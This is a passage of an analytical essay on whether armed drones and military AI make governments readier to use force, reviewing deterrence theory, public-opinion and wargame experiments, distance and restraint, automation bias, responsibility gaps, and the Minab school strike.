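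Cheaper fighting could instead help prevent war, by making threats of force so believable that nobody has to carry them out. Amy Zegart argues this in *Deterrence in the Drone Age* (2014), contrary to a long tradition in deterrence theory.

The traditional view is that threats are believable when they require a sacrifice a bluffer wouldn't make. During the Cold War the United States kept troops in Germany who could not have stopped a Soviet invasion, but everyone knew that their deaths would have drawn the country into the war. Zegart replies that such a sacrifice shows a willingness to start fighting but gives little evidence of a willingness to continue. Voters tire of casualties, and adversaries know this. A state with armed drones can threaten to send them "all day long, with no risk to me", and the threat is plausible because carrying it out is easy.

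The bargaining model can show how this would work. Suppose that A holds 0.4 of a disputed good, has an even chance of winning all of it in a war, and threatens to attack unless B gives it more. If war costs A 0.2, fighting is worth 0.3 to A, which is less than it already has, so B can safely ignore the threat. If the cost falls to 0.05, fighting is worth 0.45, so A would attack if ignored, and B does better to hand over a little more than 0.05 than to be attacked. If B knows all this, it makes the concession and there is no war.

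In her later research, Zegart limits her claim to states with armed drones facing states without them, as Stanford FSI's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds* explains. She means future drones that amount to fighter jets without pilots, not the Predators, Reapers and quadcopters that armies were already using. The claim doesn't cover Russia and Ukraine, which both have huge numbers of drones. Her evidence includes a survey of foreign military officers.

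The usual reply is that using force with little sacrifice signals weak resolve. Gartzke argues that a state that sends machines shows that it is sensitive to casualties, and that it may have chosen to fight only because fighting required little sacrifice. An opponent could conclude that killing a few of its people will make it leave, as the United States left Somalia after the warlord Mohamed Farrah Aidid's forces killed 18 Americans. Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain's book *Cheap Threats* (2016) applies a similar argument to US foreign policy. In her view, drones, contractors, a volunteer army and deficit spending let the United States use force with so little sacrifice that opponents can no longer tell from its threats which demands are serious.

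The evidence for that is thin. Sechser's *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy* reports Chamberlain's finding that 55% of US threats meant to change an opponent's behaviour succeeded during the Cold War and 25% afterwards. But there were only 19 cases, and Sechser doubts three of the Cold War successes. If those three are counted as failures, the Cold War rate drops to 27%, almost the same as the later rate.

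Sechser also argues that opponents may doubt a threat that is easy to carry out because American force is easy to use only up to a point. In 2011 the United States could bomb Libya at little risk, but removing Muammar Qaddafi against determined resistance might have taken a ground war, and President Obama had publicly ruled out sending ground troops. Qaddafi correctly took this as a signal that the United States cared a great deal about avoiding losses.

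A cheap threat is believable when the cheap weapon can do everything that was threatened, and unconvincing when success would require something expensive. I think this distinction settles most of the disagreement. Sterbenz and Trager reach a compatible view by comparing opponents. Moving autonomous weapons to the border may be enough to threaten a weak target, because the war would be cheap too. The same move would prove almost nothing to a nuclear power, and a state would still have to put people at risk to show that it was serious.

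A believable threat can still fail if the target doesn't expect to be left alone after giving in. A state that can strike again at almost no cost has trouble promising that it won't. Grieco and Hutto, quoted in the Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021), argue that drones are good at hurting terrorist groups but bad at assuring them of restraint, and that they are poor tools of coercion in counterterrorism.

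Wars could become more common even if threats succeed more often. Sterbenz and Trager expect states with autonomous weapons to take up minor disputes that were never worth a fight before. In Fearon's game, this happens when a falls below C, and a dispute that carried no risk of war begins to carry some. Zegart could be right that weak states will usually give in to threats that are easy to carry out, but powerful states would be making demands they didn't make before, and some of those demands could lead to war.

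## Have drones lowered the threshold for using force?

The use of remotely operated drones provides the best available evidence on whether governments attack more readily when their own people are safe. The United States first tried to kill a particular person with an armed drone in October 2001, so researchers have many years of decisions to study. Most of the evidence is about the United States, which used its drones mainly against militants who could not hit the pilots.

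A lower threshold could lead to more small strikes, more wars, or small strikes that grow into unplanned wars. Drones could cause one of these without the others. For example, a government might bomb militants more often but remain just as reluctant to invade a country.

### Public opinion

The usual explanation for how drones make it easier to use force is that voters more readily support an attack that puts no soldiers in danger. Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, tested this on Americans. In one experiment, people read a mock news story about a planned US attack on al-Qaeda bases in Yemen and rated the plan on a seven-point scale. The researchers randomly varied whether the attack would use drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers. They ran the experiment on a representative sample of 1,000 adults and again on 1,202 people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's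 marketplace for small online jobs.

Drones got modestly more support than paratroopers. In the representative sample, the odds of a higher rating were 28% lower for paratroopers than for drones after adjusting for characteristics such as age and party. Without that adjustment, the odds were 21% lower, and the difference was only weakly significant. Respondents expected more American casualties from a ground attack, but they thought all three attacks were about equally likely to succeed and to kill civilians. This suggests that they preferred drones because they wanted to keep soldiers safe.

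In both samples, support for drone strikes was not reliably higher than support for strikes by crewed aircraft. Walsh and Schulzke think this is because the public already sees air attacks as safe, since militants hardly ever shoot down American planes. If they are right, most of the political advantage that critics attribute to drones came earlier, with air superiority over weak opponents. Other surveys have found a larger gap, including one in which people were twice as likely to support drone strikes as piloted ones.

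Another experiment tested for moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear the losses. People recruited through Mechanical Turk read about a plan to help Iraqi troops defend a bridge. Half read that there were good alternatives to an American attack, and the other half read that the alternatives were unlikely to work. If drones create moral hazard, good alternatives should reduce support for sending soldiers but make little difference to support for sending drones.

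Good alternatives reduced support for every kind of attack. The regression results imply that they cut the odds of stronger support by 55% for ground troops, 49% for drones and 37% for crewed aircraft. With under 400 people in each group, the difference between ground troops and drones is well within the margin of error. The experiment is good evidence against the idea that people stop caring about alternatives once drones are available, but it could have missed a smaller drop in how much they care. The alternatives were fairly warlike, such as dropping weapons to the Iraqi troops or flying in reinforcements, so the experiment didn't test whether drones make people impatient with diplomacy.

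Even the modest preference for drones over soldiers may partly come from how the researchers asked about it. People who read that a government has chosen drones may draw conclusions about the conflict itself, such as how dangerous it would be to send troops. To prevent this, McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, repeated Walsh's earlier design in three new experiments, but led people to believe that the weather had determined the choice of weapon. Support for the drone attack and the ground attack no longer differed.

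Precision can also make the public more demanding. In another of Walsh and Schulzke's experiments, people who read that a weapon was accurate were more upset by civilian deaths than people who read that it was inaccurate, although the number of deaths was the same. *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?*, published by the Irregular Warfare Initiative, describes a more recent experiment in which civilian harm was also the strongest reason for opposing a strike. The researchers think this encourages governments to rely on weapons that seem precise and limited, and to use them below the level of a major war.

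Walsh and Schulzke conclude that drones probably add too little public support to change how often wars happen. This is a fair reading of the surveys, but it applies only to wars that depend on public enthusiasm, and a president can order a single strike without first persuading anyone.

### What presidents did

In *Presidential Risk Orientation and Force Employment Decisions*, Macdonald and Schneider (2017) estimated George W. Bush's and Barack Obama's willingness to take risks by analysing the verbs each president used. They compared this with the use of crewed and unmanned weapons during the war in Afghanistan from 2001 to 2013. Bush's attitude to risk changed with the situation, while Obama's stayed much the same.

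*How Will Trump Wage War?*, a later article by Macdonald and Schneider, summarizes the result: Obama relied heavily on drones because he disliked risk, while Bush was readier to send crewed aircraft. Unmanned strikes in Somalia, Yemen and Pakistan rose from around 50 under Bush to more than 500 under Obama.

This comparison covers only two presidents, and the second had more and better drones than the first, as Macdonald and Schneider acknowledge. It is also about which weapon a president picks, rather than whether he uses force at all. If Obama sent drones where Bush would have sent planes or soldiers, the threshold for using force didn't change.

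Whether drones lowered the threshold for using force depends partly on what would have happened without them. In some cases, there would probably have been no attack. A 2018 paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, includes an insider's recollection that drones offered options where there had been none, or none so simple. The paper was part of a study of how policymakers saw drones. In other cases, drones replaced bloodier uses of force. Obama had promised to bring troops home from Iraq and Afghanistan, and drones let him withdraw some of them while still attacking militants.

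The number of strikes also depended on the rules governing them. According to Walsh and Schulzke, the United States carried out four drone strikes in Pakistan in 2007, when it attacked only named leaders. In early 2008 it began to allow attacks on groups of armed men who behaved like militants, and there were about 35 strikes that year and about 120 in 2010. The number then fell to 73 in 2011 and 48 in 2012. Stricter rules from early 2012 may have contributed to the fall, but it had already begun in 2011. Drones made all these strikes possible, but they don't explain why there were about 30 times as many in 2010 as in 2007.

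The best evidence that drones lowered the threshold comes from the timing of strikes. In *Strategic Drones*, Alfano, Clarr and colleagues (2025) compared US strikes in Afghanistan, Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen with the US electoral calendar. Between 2009 and 2016, the weekly incidence of drone strikes rose by 35 percentage points in the five weeks before presidential and midterm elections, from an average of 76%. Those figures add up to more than 100%, so the direction of the estimate is more informative than its exact size. Piloted airstrikes didn't increase in those weeks.

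The militants' behaviour is an unlikely explanation, because they would have had to time their activity to American elections, and the researchers checked for this. The researchers also used the weather as a natural experiment. When unusual cloud prevented strikes in one country before an election, strikes in the other three increased, but this didn't happen at other times of the year. Drone strikes were also more likely in weeks when cable news covered the president more negatively, and the researchers again found no such pattern for piloted strikes.

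If an approaching election contributed to decisions to launch drone strikes but not piloted ones, the threshold for using force was lower when no pilot was at risk. After the elections, strikes returned to their usual level. If the military had only brought forward strikes it was going to carry out anyway, the number would more likely have fallen below that level, so at least some of the strikes probably would not have happened otherwise.

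However, there were only four such elections, all under one president. Alfano and colleagues found no similar pattern under Donald Trump, who handed much of the authority over strikes to the military. Obama's White House approved strikes itself, and he mentioned them more in speeches before elections. Drones gave presidents an opportunity to use force for political gain, but whether they took it depended on the president and on who approved the strikes.

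### Strikes that don't count as "hostilities"

Low risk can also remove a legal obstacle. The War Powers Resolution, passed in 1973 in response to the Vietnam War, generally requires a president to end US involvement in "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress has authorised it. The law doesn't define "hostilities".

In March 2011 the United States joined an air campaign against Muammar Qaddafi's forces in Libya. The War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit ran out in May, and the campaign continued without authorisation from Congress. In June, Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the operation didn't amount to "hostilities" under the law. He argued that the mission was limited, that American forces faced little danger, that the risk of escalation was low, and that the military means were limited. No American ground troops took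 part in the fighting, and there were no American casualties.

Drones were part of this. Walsh and Schulzke cite the Pentagon's figure of 145 drone strikes in Libya between 23 April and 20 October. But the United States also flew crewed aircraft, and one of its fighters had crashed there in March, though both crew members survived. Koh's argument was controversial even inside the government. The New York Times reported that Obama had overruled the Pentagon's general counsel and the acting head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, who both thought the operation did count as hostilities.

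The Trump administration used a similar argument in 2025. That September it began attacking boats in the Caribbean that it accused of carrying drugs, and it later extended the attacks to the Pacific. The strikes had killed more than 60 people by the start of November, when the 60 days were about to run out. The Washington Post then reported that the head of the Office of Legal Counsel had told members of Congress that the law didn't apply. An administration official said that drones launched from ships carried out most of the strikes, and that the ships were too far away for the people on the boats to endanger any Americans.

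The reported 2025 argument about the boats goes further than Koh's because it relies mainly on the safety of Americans. Koh treated the safety of American forces as one of four considerations, and he also relied on the narrow aims of a campaign that the United Nations Security Council had authorised. Taken literally, the 2025 argument would exempt even a very large attack as long as the victims couldn't fight back, because the number of people killed on the other side makes no difference.

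In the bargaining model, a hard vote in the legislature can keep war politically difficult even when soldiers are safe. But if the safety of soldiers is itself a reason not to hold the vote, then making them safe removes both the fear of casualties and the vote. A president would not need voters to prefer drones, so this could happen even if the surveys are accurate in finding that they hardly do.

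But officials made both arguments after the attacks had begun, to justify continuing them, so neither is evidence that low risk caused the decision to start. Presidents have also bypassed Congress without using drones. In 1999 Bill Clinton used crewed aircraft to bomb Yugoslavia for 78 days without specific authorisation, and his lawyers argued that Congress had in effect approved the campaign by funding it.

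### When someone shoots down a drone

Drones could also prevent small clashes from growing, because a government that loses a machine has less to avenge than one that loses a crew.

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone worth about $130 million. Trump approved strikes in response, then called them off ten minutes before they were due, by his own account. He said he had learned that they would kill about 150 people, which was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". The United States carried out a cyberattack instead. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) says the two countries avoided a wider war because the aircraft was a drone, and Trump said that a person on board would have made "a big, big difference".

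Trump first approved the strikes on Iran knowing that nobody had been aboard the lost drone, and he called them off only minutes before they would have begun. His explanation cited the expected Iranian deaths as well as the empty aircraft, so he might have gone ahead if the target could have been bombed without killing anyone.

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested whether such restraint is typical. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each the same crisis between two invented countries, one of them an American ally. The other country shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft in the ally's airspace. The aircraft was a Predator drone for four teams and a plane whose four crew members died for the other three. Each team had half an hour to recommend a response.

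All three teams that lost a crew recommended a military strike, and none of the teams that lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, the chance that the three teams recommending strikes would all be the ones that had lost a crew is 1 in 35, which is low for such a small experiment. The teams' discussions were consistent with this result. People who had lost a drone made jokes, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." On a team that had lost a crew, an army colonel said that the gloves were off.

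The crew died in every version with a crewed plane, so the games can't separate the effect of having people on board from the effect of their deaths. Lin-Greenberg addressed this by surveying 158 US military officers about scenarios in which the pilot was killed, captured or rescued. Officers chose a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

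The game had other limits. The players were military people, but elected leaders make the final decision and may care more about public anger. The opponent was scripted, so the game could not test whether a mild response would have calmed the crisis or encouraged another attack. The teams that lost drones still responded, and one wanted fighter jets to escort the next drones and threatened to use force if there was another attack. Escorts would have put pilots back in danger and made a second shootdown much more serious.

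Two real incidents in 2015 resemble the experiment. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later, Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The countries and setting were the same, but a jet is also more valuable than a drone and more humiliating to lose.

Restraint after losing a drone may encourage rivals to shoot down more of them. In a separate wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players might be more willing to shoot at a rival's drones if they expect little retaliation. MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* describes a similar pattern in Europe in 2025. NATO countries typically tried to shoot down Russian drones that entered their territory, but when three Russian fighter jets flew into Estonian airspace in September, NATO intercepted them without firing. Both examples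 fit Lin-Greenberg's view that drones make conflicts more common but less severe.

### From strikes to wars

There is good evidence that drones have led to more small strikes. American drone strikes before elections are the clearest evidence, because they can be compared with piloted strikes. The sharp rise in strikes under Obama also fits, but it is weaker evidence because so much else changed at the same time.

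There is little evidence that drones have led to more wars. The surveys suggest that any increase in public support for using force is small. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 with about 150,000 troops, so the safety of its soldiers can't explain that decision. A better test would compare how often countries go to war before and after they acquire armed drones. But countries that expect to fight are more likely to buy them, so even a clear increase would be hard to attribute to the drones.

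Part of the answer depends on what counts as a war. Walsh and Schulzke cite estimates that about 421 drone strikes in Pakistan killed between 2,476 and 3,989 people, or six to nine per strike. At that rate, the roughly 120 strikes in 2010 would have killed between 700 and 1,150 people. Conflict researchers commonly use 1,000 battle deaths a year as the minimum for a war. Some of the dead were civilians, and the rate may have been different in 2010, but a campaign of small strikes can evidently become about as deadly as a small war without anyone deciding to start one.

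The evidence on whether strikes escalate into larger wars is mixed. The wargames and the cases from 2015 and 2019 support the idea that losing a drone provokes less retaliation than losing a crew, but they only cover the side that loses the drone. The side that a drone attacks loses lives as it would in any other attack, so it has no similar reason for restraint.

Later events between the United States and Iran illustrate this. In December 2019 a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor, and the United States blamed an Iranian-backed militia and bombed it. On 3 January 2020 an American drone killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in Baghdad. Iran then fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed US troops. The fighting stopped there, but the United States had used a drone to take a much greater risk than the one Trump had avoided when he cancelled the retaliation less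 than seven months earlier.

About four months after the first boat strike, the United States fought a brief war against Venezuela. This sequence fits the fear that small strikes lead to bigger ones. But the two governments had been in conflict for years, and American soldiers went into Caracas to seize President Nicolás Maduro. A government that depended on drones to keep its people safe would not have chosen that operation.

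### How far the evidence applies to autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon protects its own side's soldiers in much the same way as a remotely operated drone, so the evidence from drones on this point should apply to autonomous weapons too. That includes the finding that the public sees little difference between a drone and a plane that no enemy can reach. The comparison is weaker in other respects.

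Drone strikes need a lot of people. Leaked military documents cited by Alfano and colleagues describe how analysts built a file on each target and passed it up the chain of command to the president. After the president approved, the military had 60 days to strike before the analysts had to start again. A state that lets machines find and select targets could avoid much of this work. Autonomous weapons might therefore produce more small strikes than the drone record suggests, because the supply of analysts and the president's attention limited the number of drone strikes.

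Public attitudes may raise the threshold for using force. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a summary of a cross-national experiment from February 2026, reports that surveys often find opposition to autonomous weapons, although experiments in the United States suggest that people's views depend on the circumstances. It also warns that many experiments use terrorists as the target, which may inflate approval. If people dislike a machine choosing whom to kill, a leader could face more opposition for using an autonomous weapon than for using a drone. This would raise the threshold only if voters knew which kind of weapon had carried out the strike.

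The restraint that follows the loss of a machine might not last either. Lin-Greenberg expects repeated losses to provoke stronger responses once they begin to weaken a country's forces. An army that relied on autonomous weapons for most of its fighting could not treat their destruction as minor, since losing them would leave it unable to defend itself. Machines could also react to each other before people had a chance to show restraint, a problem called machine-speed escalation.

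Most American drone strikes targeted people who couldn't retaliate in kind. *Ghost in the Machine*, an essay in the Texas National Security Review, argues that when opponents are evenly matched and fighting for survival, each side escalates until the war again requires large numbers of people. The essay relies on history going back to Thucydides and doesn't test its argument on modern weapons, but its warning about equal opponents is reasonable. A leader who has learned from years of strikes on militants that machines keep soldiers safe could be badly wrong about a war with a country with just as many machines.

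Decision-support systems don't remove crews from danger as drones do. Software that ranks targets for a crewed bomber reduces the crew's risk only if it also shortens the campaign or finds the enemy's air defences first. If such software makes governments more willing to go to war, it probably does so by making them expect a quick victory, and research on drones and casualties can't show whether that happens.

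## Does distance from killing weaken restraint and responsibility?

In Glavcom's account of the argument, AI makes force more likely by putting technical links between the people who decide on a strike and the killing. "Distance" can mean three things here:

- Physical distance is the space between attacker and target.
- Emotional distance is how little the attacker perceives of the target as a person.
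- Causal distance is the number of people and machines between an order and a death.

Physical and psychological distance can change in opposite directions. A drone pilot may be thousands of kilometres from a man and still watch him eat with his family.

Leaders were physically remote from war long before drones. The last British monarch to lead troops in battle was George II, in 1743, and a president who orders an air strike is equally far from its victims whether or not the aircraft has a crew. But AI can put more machines between leaders and the results of their orders, and it can change what leaders learn about the people they kill. Drones move operators physically away from their targets, but the operators' emotional distance depends on what their screens show. An Israeli officer approving names from Lavender could know little about a person beyond the system's classification.

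### Experiments on killing at a distance

Abraham Rutchick and colleagues (2017) tested physical distance with ladybirds, in an experiment described in Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier*. They showed 317 students a machine that appeared to grind up insects. Each student received ten ladybirds in capsules, with instructions to kill at least two and permission to kill them all. Some students sat two feet from the machine, while others operated it from another room and saw and heard it over a video link. The students in the same room killed fewer. (The machine was a fake, and no ladybirds died.)

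Half of the remote students believed the machine was in the same building, and the other half believed it was across the country. This made no significant difference, so the researchers concluded that psychological remoteness matters more than physical distance. If the same is true in war, a drone pilot in Nevada is no more detached than a gunner firing at map coordinates over the next hill, and armies already had this detachment with artillery. But killing insects is very different from killing people. The students had also been told to kill some insects, so the experiment measured how far they went beyond their instructions, not whether they would have killed without them.

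In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the 1960s, volunteers were told to give electric shocks to a human "victim", an actor who pretended to receive them. When the victim was out of sight in another room, 26 of 40 volunteers obeyed the experimenter up to the maximum shock. When the victim was in the same room, 16 of 40 did. Milgram also tested causal distance by giving volunteers a supporting task while someone else pressed the switch, and 37 of 40 continued to the maximum shock. Wesley Kilham and Leon Mann found a similar effect in 1974. In their study, 54% of the volunteers who only passed on the order obeyed fully, compared with 28% of those who had to press the switch.

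These results support Glavcom's explanation better than the ladybird findings do, although some of Milgram's volunteers later said they had doubted the shocks were real. But the intermediaries in these experiments were people, and most of Kilham and Mann's switch-pressers eventually refused. A human intermediary adds causal distance but can also refuse. A weapon that replaces several soldiers may therefore weaken restraint even though it shortens the causal chain, because fewer people can refuse.

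### Drone crews

Some drone crews suffer psychologically from their work, which suggests that distance doesn't simply numb people. Wayne Chappelle and colleagues (2014) surveyed 1,084 US Air Force drone operators and found that 4.3% had symptoms severe enough to meet the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. That is lower than the 10% to 18% that studies have found among troops returning from deployment, but the enemy couldn't reach the drone operators. Jean Otto and Bryant Webber (2013) compared the medical records of 709 drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. After adjusting for differences such as age and earlier mental health problems, they found similar rates of mental health diagnoses in the two groups.

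The camera is a likely reason, because a drone crew may follow someone for days, see the strike and then stay to count the bodies, whereas a bomber crew drops its weapons and leaves. Long shifts and the daily commute between war and home may also contribute, and pilots may hide symptoms that could ground them, so neither study isolates the effect of killing.

Being many steps removed from a killing doesn't always prevent guilt. *Crimes of Dispassion*, by Renic and Schwarz, opens with Claude Eatherly, an American pilot who played a relatively minor part in the bombing of Hiroshima and later became a psychiatric patient, tormented by guilt.

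However, a pilot can fire without hesitation every time the order comes and still have nightmares for years. In a 2015 open letter, four former US drone operators described both their own suffering and an institution "callous to the death of children and other innocents", as quoted in an essay on a Utrecht University website. The testimony of four critics can't show how common such callousness was, but it suggests that a sensitive operator may provide little restraint inside an organisation that rewards strikes.

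Ukraine's points system for drone hits raises the same concern, and it alarmed the British defence chief, Sir Richard Knighton. Units can exchange their points for drones and other equipment. Glavcom reports that a screen at the headquarters Knighton visited displays the totals. His alarm is not evidence that operators have become less careful. The system could even encourage mercy, as Ukrainian officials have said that a captured soldier earns more points than a dead one, but an operator who holds fire because a target might be a civilian earns none.

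### Accepting what the machine proposes

When software proposes targets, the officer who reviews them is supposed to provide the restraint. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can make that review nearly worthless. The Israeli publication +972 reported that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time. If so, a list of 37,000 people would include about 3,700 errors. Reviewers who caught 80% of them would leave 740, but reviewers who checked only that each target was male would miss almost every man listed by mistake.

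In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how readily people defer to advice from an AI system or a human analyst. About 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received a recommendation and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most.

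The participants were members of the public with no lives depending on their answers, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in an operations room. The pattern is still a concern for armed forces introducing AI quickly, because a short training course might move an officer from too much suspicion to too much trust. Soldiers can also trust automation too much. In 2003, American crews using Patriot missile batteries, which could identify incoming threats largely automatically, shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet in Iraq, killing three allied airmen. The British inquiry found that the Patriot system had mistaken the British aircraft for an enemy missile.

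### What is known about leaders

Almost all of this research is about students, members of the public or military personnel, but the claim that AI makes wars easier to start is about presidents and prime ministers. There is almost no direct evidence about these leaders, because there are few of them, researchers can't randomly assign them to different kinds of war, and their accounts of their own decisions are self-serving.

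The available evidence is mostly anecdotal. When Trump called off strikes on Iran in 2019, he was thousands of kilometres away and would never have seen the victims, yet by his own account an estimate of the deaths was enough to stop him. If his account is accurate, information about deaths can restrain a leader despite every kind of distance, if it arrives in time.

AI could make such information easier to get, for instance by estimating civilian deaths for every option, or harder to notice among more flattering numbers. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, leans towards the second possibility. He told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the military mainly uses its targeting systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". This is one expert's interpretation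 of one war, and it describes leaders misjudging whether force will work, which is different from indifference to the dead. But a leader who receives a daily count of targets destroyed could easily have both problems.

In 1981, the law professor Roger Fisher suggested implanting the US nuclear launch codes next to a volunteer's heart, so that the president would have to kill one person with a knife before killing millions. Friends of his in the Pentagon objected that this might distort the president's judgment, but Fisher thought that distance itself distorts judgment. That disagreement is still unresolved. Even if closeness makes people hesitate, they may not hesitate in the right cases.

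### Who is to blame when a machine chooses?

Distance might also matter after the killing, when someone has to answer for it. The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known version of this worry in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. A human pilot who did this would be a war criminal. Sparrow's argument about the machine goes roughly like this:

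1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it. To kill people without anyone being answerable is to treat them as vermin.
2. The programmer is the wrong person to blame. The programmer may have warned the army about the system's limits, and a machine that learns from experience will make choices that its makers could neither predict nor control. Parents, similarly, don't answer for everything their grown children do.
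3. The commander is the wrong person too. The commander sent the machine but did not choose the target, and the more freely the machine chooses, the less its actions depend on the commander's orders.
4. The machine can't be to blame, because holding someone responsible involves being able to punish them, and a machine can't suffer.
5. Nobody else is a plausible candidate, so using such weapons is unjust.

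The result is a responsibility gap, a wrongful harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible because a machine's choice caused it. The argument makes accountability a condition of fighting justly, though the traditional criteria do not list it. It also depends heavily on how independent the machine is. The second step fails if the harm comes from an ordinary bug that the program's makers should have found, and the third fails if the weapon does what its commander expects.

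Sparrow seems to doubt that the drone strike in Zaporizhzhia had reached that point. In Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), he said it wasn't clear to him that the weapon was fully autonomous, because humans had chosen to attack gas cylinders, chosen the petrol station and launched the drone. By the same reasoning, the reported test near Bakhmut leaves no responsibility gap, because people who release drones expecting them to kill everyone in an area are responsible for the deaths there. Sparrow's argument, as he stated it, also doesn't cover decision-support systems, since a person approves each target, though automation bias can make that approval a weak basis for blame.

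### Three replies

The most direct reply is that commanders are responsible for the weapons they choose. A commander who uses a predictable weapon can foresee roughly what it will do, and so can be blamed for choosing it. Releasing an unpredictable weapon near people is reckless, like letting a dangerous dog loose in a playground, so the commander can be blamed for that choice too.

This works for most cases, but it leaves out a machine with a good record. Suppose an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong people half as often as soldiers do, and its rare errors are impossible to predict. A commander who uses it has arguably done the right thing. If it then bombs surrendering soldiers, nobody has been reckless. Defenders of autonomous weapons can call this an accident for which nobody is to blame, like a shell that lands short because of a hidden flaw. Sparrow would answer that a shell doesn't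 select its victims. The disagreement is then about whether a machine's selection is the kind of choice for which someone must be held responsible. For present weapons, which match camera images against categories of object, "accident" seems the better description.

Another reply is to make states compensate victims. International law already holds a state responsible for violations by its armed forces. In 2016 the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed extending this with "war torts", under which a state would owe compensation for serious harm from its autonomous weapons even if no individual had committed a crime. Victims could then be compensated without a search for a guilty person. But compensation doesn't hold the guilty person to account when there is one, and a government that won't admit to a strike is unlikely to pay for it.

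Finally, machines can keep records. A soldier may forget or lie, but a weapon could store what its sensors detected, what it classified as a target and who released it. In Zaporizhzhia, Ukrainian investigators learned what the system could recognise from the unencrypted memory of crashed drones. But a log may record that a neural network labelled a bus as a tank without recording why. The army that owns the weapon usually owns the log too, so records help only if someone outside the chain of command can see them.

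In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, the political theorist Elke Schwarz (2026) argues that work on "responsible AI" has concentrated on making systems comply with the law, but that what is lawful isn't always ethical. She traces "responsibility" to Latin words for pledging in return. In her view, being responsible means answering to other people, which requires seeing those affected by force as humans and not as data points. She wants us to ask whether current choices are leading to a more violent future, rather than how to make weapons legally compliant.

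Her account explains why a bereaved family might still feel that nobody had answered to them, even after compensation and a complete log. It is less useful for deciding whom to blame, and much of it would apply to any large military bureaucracy, since armies reduced people to entries on lists before they had AI.

### The school in Minab

The strike on the school in Minab, in the first hours of the Iran war, is a real case against which to test these arguments. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that United Nations investigators counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. Within two weeks of the strike, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible.

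Many people at first suspected that AI was to blame for the strike on a school in Iran. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that human error was the cause, citing former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They said the compound next to the school was probably on a list of targets that the US military had compiled over decades, so software probably didn't have to find it that morning. Analysts had missed, or failed to record, public information about the school. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since comparing satellite images or searching the internet could have revealed it. That may be true, but it is a guess about what a system could have done. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that the US military's targeting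 became more accurate when it introduced Maven.

The claim that AI had nothing to do with it became harder to defend in September, when Bloomberg reported on an unpublished Pentagon review. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises its findings, though his headline goes further than they do. Officials involved in the review listed overreliance on AI as one of several causes:

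- An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that had no connection to the main database, so the outdated entry stayed.
- The Pentagon had cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90%. The team at Central Command, which ran the war, had gone from ten people to one, and no such specialist reviewed the site.
- Maven had reduced the work of building and checking target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff reportedly expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and it didn't.

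The last of these would be a kind of automation bias that Horowitz and Kahn's experiment didn't test. On this account, people at Minab erred by treating the absence of a warning as a sign that all was well, whereas participants in the experiment could err by following bad advice.

According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". This account and the earlier one could both be true if the alerts only flagged the data as old, while staff expected Maven to detect that it was wrong. But the earlier account suggests that people trusted software too much, while this one suggests that they overrode it because they were in a hurry.

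It is well established that an American missile hit the school and that the targeting data was out of date. It is plausible that reliance on Maven contributed, but that claim rests on unnamed officials describing a document that the Pentagon hasn't released. There is no public evidence that AI proposed the school as a target. It is also unclear whether more time would have saved the children, because the reviewers might have spent it looking at the same outdated database.

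Nobody is publicly known to have been punished. Trump at first blamed Iran, although the US military had evidence of its own role almost immediately, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that in October advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff the report would stay unpublished at least until after the 3 November elections. Hegseth said on 20 October that the investigation was continuing and its results would come in due time, according to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti.

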